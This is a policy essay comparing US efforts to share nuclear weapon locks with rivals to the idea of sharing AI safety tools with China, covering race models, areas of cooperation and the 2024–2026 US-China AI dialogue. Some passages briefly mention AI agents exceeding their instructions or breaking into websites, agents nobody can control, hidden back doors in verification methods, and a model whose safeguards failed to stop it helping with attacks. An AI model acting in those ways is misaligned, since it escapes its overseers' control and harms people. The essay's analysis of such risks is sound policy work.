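The idea for nuclear locks came out of American worries about weapons in Europe. In 1960 an American inspection team visited an airfield in Germany where a German pilot sat in an aircraft loaded with working American nuclear bombs. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he took off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team who later ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

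In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible aims for the locks, each harder to achieve than the last: to stop a deranged individual, to meet the legal and political requirements for American control, to keep troops from using weapons without orders in a crisis or in combat, and to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it.

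The first locks were simple. Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical switch that needed a preset number. Some bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, and troops would keep the plug in a safe that could destroy its contents. Wiesner expected the programme to cost about $23 million and finish by August 1964. He thought the locks would protect against a deranged individual and deter troops from acting alone. The locks could not fully protect a stolen weapon, because a thief with enough time and skill might wire around them.

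Engineers later put the lock deep inside the weapon. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. By the late 1980s, American specialists believed that even a thief with the weapon's drawings and a national laboratory's skills could not set it off without the code.

This makes the later locks much harder to share. Anyone can understand a combination lock over a socket from a short description, but a built-in lock has to fit the weapon's wiring and electronics, so another country cannot simply copy it into a different weapon.

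### Why help an enemy?

A state that fears its enemy's nuclear weapons still has good reason to want them locked. A missile fired by a rogue officer does as much damage as one fired on orders, and the victim may retaliate before learning that the enemy's leaders did not order the attack. Terrorists who steal a weapon could use it against anyone.

Ding and earlier scholars also describe several reasons to refuse help. Helping a new nuclear state can look like approval, and may encourage others to build weapons in the hope of similar treatment. Help makes existing weapons less dangerous but also reduces the drawbacks of having them, a dilemma that Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou analysed in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996).

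A recipient that feels safer may also take more risks. The American armed forces resisted PALs for years, and accepted them partly because locks would let them spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them. Another country could reason in the same way. Experts generally believed that Pakistan kept its warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime, a crude but effective protection. With reliable locks, it might have decided to keep complete weapons ready for use.

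Leaders who help an enemy with its nuclear forces can expect political attacks at home, and they cannot point to the accidents they prevented. They also risk revealing secrets about their own weapons, because engineers who explain how a built-in lock works may have to disclose something about the warhead around it or about how to defeat the same lock on an American weapon.

Recipients fear instead that the lock contains a hidden back door. A PAL is supposed to make a weapon unusable, so a secret second code could let the supplying country disable the weapon in a war. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected American locks would contain such a "kill switch". This fear, too, is greater with built-in locks, which are harder to inspect.

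A supplier can get around the problem by explaining the principles and letting the recipient build its own lock. The United States used a similar method when it secretly helped France with its nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Under what officials called "negative guidance", French scientists described what they planned to do and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. The French kept control of their designs, and the Americans volunteered little. But the method requires repeated meetings between people who understand the subject and trust one another.

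### Ding's four cases

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Ding asks why states that could benefit from making a rival's nuclear weapons safer only sometimes share the technology to do so. He uses archives and 20 interviews to study four American decisions about nuclear locks, known as permissive action links (PALs).

His explanation depends on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that passes between people who work together and cannot be fully written down. An engineer may know from years of testing which switch faults are harmless and which could make the lock fail, but may never have written this down. A simple lock requires little tacit knowledge, so one state can explain it to another without much contact. Ding argues that even governments that want to share a complex lock will fail unless their engineers already meet regularly. The engineers need those meetings to pass on know-how and to learn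 how much they can discuss without giving away secrets.

| | Little technical cooperation | Regular technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple lock** | Sharing can succeed: Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Sharing can succeed: none of the four cases |
| **Complex lock** | Sharing fails: China, 1990–1999; Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Sharing can succeed: Russia, 1994–2007 |

The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to adopt the same kind of nuclear locks. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a public speech. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, but it is unclear how much American statements influenced them.

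U.S. cooperation with Russia began after the Soviet Union collapsed, when American officials feared that someone would steal Soviet weapons or nuclear material. The two countries' weapons laboratories started working together in 1992. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of nuclear warheads. *U.S.-Russian Partnership for Advancing a Nuclear Security Agenda* (Khlopkov, Konukhov et al., 2012) credits two decades of cooperation with creating regular contact between nuclear scientists and overcoming some of the suspicion left by the Cold War. Ding sees this as an example of how countries share complex technology when their engineers already know each other.

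China asked for help with PALs, but the Clinton administration refused, reportedly because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that militants might get hold of one. By late 2007, according to the New York Times report, the United States had spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. The help included helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, but not PALs. Pakistani officials have said they developed their own coded locks, but outsiders cannot check this claim.

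### How the Chinese exchanges ended

The best evidence for testing Ding's argument comes from Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in many of the exchanges with China. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a Chinese request for PALs well before the period Ding studied. When Agnew, by then a private citizen, visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s, the scientists there asked him for help with the locks. He took the request to Washington, but the Department of Energy turned it down, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

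The legal reason for not sharing locks with China looks weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping non-nuclear-weapon states to get nuclear weapons, but it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China tested one in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. The treaty also forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, but a lock for a weapon that China already controlled would do neither. The legal objection is stronger for Pakistan, which the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state.

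Contact between the two countries' weapons scientists grew over the next decade. Chinese weapons designers visited Los Alamos in 1988, and Americans toured the Chinese test site in 1990. When Hecker led a delegation to China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994, his hosts were particularly interested in working together on weapon safety and security. He and his colleagues had concluded that China relied on strict procedures to prevent accidents, because its designers had focused on making weapons that worked. For example, the Americans believed that an accidental explosion at a single point in a Chinese warhead might set off a nuclear blast.

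Los Alamos wanted to start with basic science and the protection of nuclear material, then use the trust this created to move on to the weapons themselves. This plan was close to Ding's theory, because the scientists thought they could discuss sensitive technology only after working together on something easier.

But Washington allowed much less. The State Department limited the first exchanges to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six government bodies oversaw them. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese help for the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The exchanges expanded to civilian institutes, while Los Alamos lost its close ties to the Chinese weapons designers. The most important joint project, in June 1998, demonstrated ways to protect nuclear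 material at a civilian institute in Beijing.

In January 1999 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox finished a classified report that accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. Brandt and Hecker (2023) write in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* that the committee also accused China of using the laboratory exchanges to spy, and that independent nuclear experts disputed its accusations. Another review that year, by a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, but thought China was more likely to have used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also asked for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, including their possible value for nuclear safety and control.

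China broke off all contact with the American weapons laboratories for several years. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory, told Hecker that he wanted to resume technical cooperation. The general in charge of Chinese weapons research insisted on an official American letter saying that the earlier exchanges had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get his government to agree that the exchanges had been legal but not that they had been beneficial, and the letter never came.

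Civilian work between the United States and China recovered. The two countries secured radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress, 2020) describes how American and Chinese engineers later converted research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria to a fuel that cannot be used directly in a bomb. Even official talks on nuclear security have now stopped, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that still brings together experts from both countries.

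### Was it contact or politics?

Ding's strongest claim is that willing governments fail without regular contact between engineers. A good test would be a case in which both governments approved the transfer of a complex lock but their engineers could not manage it. The American exchanges with China are not such a case, because the United States refused the request in the early 1980s and restricted the exchanges in 1994. It never found out whether the engineers could pass on the know-how.

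The Cox Report came after those refusals, so it cannot explain them. It did close off the contact through which the scientists had hoped to move on to weapon safety. Because the political dispute ended that contact, it is hard to treat contact and politics as separate causes.

The Russian exchanges progressed faster than the Chinese ones. American and Russian weapons laboratories began their joint programme in 1992, and their governments agreed to discuss warhead safety before the end of 1994. The Chinese exchanges did not get that far in the about four and a half years they had official approval, from July 1994 until the Cox Report. Ding could reply that the amount of contact mattered more than how long it lasted, since the Russian programme was larger and more intensive, but it was larger because both governments wanted it to be.

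The United States also had stronger motives to cooperate with Russia than with China. After the Soviet collapse, the fear of theft gave Congress an urgent reason to pay for cooperation with Russia. Russian scientists were also closer to being the Americans' equals, so the Americans had more to learn from them and less to give away. Russia had inherited the results of 715 Soviet nuclear tests, whereas China had carried out only about 45 by the time it stopped testing in 1996.

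Complexity is also hard to separate from secrecy. A built-in lock takes more know-how to explain, and explaining it can reveal more about the weapon. A government that only wanted to protect its warhead designs would share simple locks and withhold complex ones, much as the United States did. It might make an exception for a country that already had advanced warheads, such as Russia.

The Pakistani case has too many possible explanations to settle the matter. American and Pakistani weapons engineers had little contact, but a treaty also discouraged help, the 1998 nuclear tests had angered the United States, and Pakistan feared a kill switch. Any of these might have prevented sharing on its own.

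The Soviet case is the best evidence against a purely political explanation. The United States was willing to help its main enemy around the time of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, so hostility alone did not rule out sharing. However, the help required almost nothing from the United States and revealed little. The case therefore supports Ding's view that simple locks are easy to share, but not his view that sharing complex ones depends on contact between engineers.

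A more modest version of Ding's argument fits the evidence better. Contact between engineers is probably necessary for sharing a complex lock, but it is not enough, and governments can prevent it. A government that may want to help a rival later therefore has to let its engineers meet the rival's before it knows what it will be willing to share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same lesson for AI.

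China may have got help with PALs anyway. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues guessed that Russia might already have provided it. Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories had begun working together in 1992, so the transfer would have been quick for countries that had been enemies until a few years earlier. It would fit Ding's theory, but the improvement in political relations between Moscow and Beijing could also explain it. No public evidence confirms the guess, and the known Russian–Chinese work was mostly on weapons science, such as calibrating pressure sensors in 1993. That cooperation was still going on in 2020, long after the Americans had lost their insight into the Chinese weapons programme.

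## Would giving AI safety tools to a rival state reduce the risk?

Jason Matheny, who became head of the research organisation RAND in 2022, proposed looking for an AI equivalent of the nuclear lock, meaning a safety technology that the United States would want its competitors to use. The US National Security Commission on AI, on which he had served, proposed the same. Sharing such a technology would probably reduce the risk if it prevented more accidents than it encouraged and did little to help the rival catch up. Some tests and security standards seem to meet both conditions, but methods for making military AI more reliable may not. So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents, but not to exchange tools.

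### Looking for an AI lock

A coded lock makes a nuclear weapon safer without making it more powerful. Few AI tools separate safety from power so clearly. The closest equivalent is probably protecting a model's weights from theft, which, like the lock, keeps out unauthorised users. The United States would benefit if criminals could not steal a powerful Chinese model. But such protection is useless if the developer publishes the weights, as several leading Chinese companies do.

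A monitor that stops an AI agent from exceeding its instructions would prevent accidents with any model, but it would also let the owner trust the agent with more work. RAND warns that the United States should not advance China's AI capabilities while making Chinese AI safer. It suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk-management procedures and incident reporting than to cooperate on technical work.

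### When a safer system gets more use

Suppose a rival state deploys an AI system 100 times a year, and each deployment has a 2% chance of a serious accident, so it can expect two accidents a year. A shared safety tool then halves the chance to 1%. If the rival trusts the system more and deploys it 150 times a year, it can expect 1.5 accidents, but if it deploys it 250 times, it can expect 2.5. The tool reduces the expected number of accidents only if the rival deploys the system fewer than 200 times a year.

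More generally, a tool that reduces the accident rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ breaks even when the number of deployments grows by a factor of

*p*₁/*p*₂

If a safety tool prevents 90% of accidents, a rival using it would have to do more than ten times as much risky activity before accidents increased. If the tool prevents only 20%, a rise of more than 25% would be enough, so a weak tool is more likely to backfire.

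People sometimes take more risks when they feel safer, but the effect is often small. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Later research on seat-belt laws found little or no such effect.

For AI, the size of the effect depends on what was limiting deployment. A Chinese chatbot company probably needs more chips and customers, and a better biology filter would do little to help it get either. An army that doesn't let AI choose targets may be holding back because it doesn't trust the system. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions. He fears that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A tool that made those recommendations more reliable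 could remove the main restraint on using them, and would also make the army more effective.

Counting accidents also treats them all as equally bad. A rival that used the tool to move AI from customer service into missile warning could have fewer accidents and still be more dangerous.

### What race models add

The break-even example leaves out how the country that shares the tool will react. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. Researchers use formal models to study when a race leads developers to cut back on safety.

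The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Being safer slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus *s* wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

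Take two teams that know each other's skill, and let *d* be the leader's advantage. The follower can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than *d*, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to it, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will hold back as long as the leader's *s* is no higher than

*d*/*e*

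This is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still stay ahead. If its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, that level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The original model has no shared tools, but one that halves the speed a team loses for each unit of safety is easy to add.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Most safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
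| No tool | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| No tool, but a smaller lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| No tool, but better relations | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Both teams have the tool | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Both have it, and sharing it halves the lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only the leader has the tool | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In this model, sharing the tool greatly reduces the risk, but the benefit disappears if sharing also halves the leader's lead. The leader does best by keeping the tool to itself, because it can then be completely safe and still win.

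Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow with the number of teams and grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. If that is right, exchanging the results of capability tests could be riskier than exchanging the methods.

The model is biased against sharing because, in it, the follower's AI causes harm only if the follower wins. In reality, Chinese and American companies both release powerful AI systems, often within months of each other, and either country's systems can cause an accident.

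Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe published a different model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in 2022. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), it combines features of a nuclear arms race and a patent race. As in an arms race, states weigh power against the risk of catastrophe, and as in a patent race, the result is uncertain and finishing first brings an advantage. The follower may therefore finish first, so its safety directly affects the risk of catastrophe.

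Suppose the follower has a 30% chance of finishing first and a 50% chance of causing a disaster if it does, while the leader has a 10% chance of causing one if it finishes first. The total risk is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. If a shared tool reduces the follower's risk to 20%, the total falls to 13%. If the tool also raises the follower's chance of finishing first to 50%, the total is 15%, still lower than without sharing. But if the leader then responds to the closer race by cutting corners on safety, and its own risk rises to 30%, the total is 25%, higher than the 22% without sharing.

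Sharing safety tools might make a state that is behind feel less need to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponents' most recent choices. A simplified game is weak evidence of how governments behave, but the result is a reason not to assume that a larger lead is always safer.

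Sharing is therefore most likely to help when the rival will deploy powerful AI anyway, the tool adds little to the rival's abilities, and the leader doesn't respond by reducing its own safety.

### Where could rivals work together?

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assess whether cooperation in four areas of work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

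| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

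*Verification* means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. It adds little to anyone's abilities because it mostly confirms what a developer has already said. But inspectors at a data centre might learn how its security works. A rival that helped to design the checking method could also hide a back door in it and fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying people to find faults in them. Countries could also avoid helping a rival catch up by checking only claims about things that all of them already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare this limit with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory using only approved sensors of a set resolution.

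*Protocols* are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting weights. The standard for protecting weights is the closest equivalent to a nuclear lock in the assessment. Countries could agree on such a standard without revealing their own defences, much as they already share encryption standards. The main danger is that a government or company will shape the standard to suit itself.

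Protocols are low-risk to share because they mostly set down what both sides already know, but for the same reason they may not teach a rival much about safety. If so, their value depends on whether they get the rival to do something it would otherwise have skipped. Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of the four areas, so their ratings do not show where cooperation would do the most good.

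*Infrastructure* includes testing software, a shared computing centre and monitors for AI agents. Testing software such as AISI's Inspect reveals few secrets, but a rival could use a computing centre to train dangerous models. Bucknall and colleagues think that working together on how to test monitors avoids the risks of testing the models themselves.

*Evaluations* are riskier to share than they may seem, because good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built this into their products. Tests for biological or cyber weapons can also reveal specialist knowledge. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk.

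These ratings are expert judgements, and nobody has measured the risks. The ratings also cover broad areas, so a government would still have to assess each tool.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Chinese government's account on gov.cn, they exchanged views on the risks of AI and how to govern it, and China argued that the United Nations should have the main role. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

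Little followed until May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to start a new dialogue between the governments, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

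The two governments announced more details in September, after Xi's visit to Washington. The official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in or by November, and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House set no date for the channel to open, and InfoCom noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

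Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Only some US states require such reports, so an American company could have an incident that the federal government never learns about.

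In November Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. This is the closest the two governments have publicly come to sharing a safety tool. It resembles the 1962 American speech about nuclear locks, because officials can describe a testing procedure without handing over anything secret.

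Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place.

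### How Chinese officials and scholars see it

At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for China and the United States to work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the US-China AI dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also repeated that the United Nations should have a central role. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

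Chinese scholars have made more specific suggestions. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers misuse by non-state actors, particularly for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the most promising place to start. In a second text, the centre warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack, and argues that neither country benefits if small groups gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had.

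Bessent has named similar topics, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the American analysts MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also want a narrow exchange of technical good practice. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, and would send technical experts along with senior officials. If Jeffrey Ding is right about the nuclear locks, engineers who got to know each other this way could find it easier to exchange something more complex later.

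Keeping export controls out of the talks may be difficult. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told AFP that discussing chips separately could improve the atmosphere. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to address the friction it had caused. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why a government that wants to slow their AI industry would give it useful tools. They might suspect a back door, as Pakistani officials did with American locks, or expect the tools to make Chinese models less competitive.

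A government can reduce that suspicion by publishing the source code and letting the recipient inspect and rebuild the tool. This works for software that runs tests, but not for a biology test whose questions must stay secret. An enclave could hide the questions while a Chinese developer ran the test, but both sides would have to trust the company that made the chip.

### Has published research already done most of this?

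A rival can already read how Anthropic trains its filters and download tools such as Petri and gpt-oss-safeguard without asking anyone. Researchers in the United States and China also work together. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although Americans do most of their AI safety research without foreign co-authors. A think tank under China's industry ministry has published safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies have signed.

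A government programme to share general methods would therefore add little. But developers hold back exact thresholds, rules for monitoring accounts and the most hazardous test questions. They also have practical experience that papers rarely capture, such as how to reduce false alarms without letting dangerous requests through. The missing test questions may matter most, because without a good biology test, a Chinese developer might not realise that a model was dangerous until after it had published the weights.

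A filter adds little protection to an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Testing before release and removing hazardous material from the training data would protect more people, because both happen before anyone has a copy. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing could therefore be more valuable than giving a rival state Anthropic's best filter.

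Publishing safety research and tools does not guarantee that companies will use them. The safeguards on Kimi K3 did not stop the model from helping with attacks, even though its developer had access to public papers and free software. More tools could help if the company lacked know-how, but not if it decided that stronger safeguards would cost too much or annoy customers.

Before the United States shared anything secret, its engineers could ask Chinese developers which free, published tools they had tried, why they had rejected the others and what they still could not do. If the developers had seriously tried the published tools and run into a particular technical problem, the United States would have a good reason to consider helping with it. If they had not tried them, pressure from customers or regulators would probably improve safety more than another tool would.
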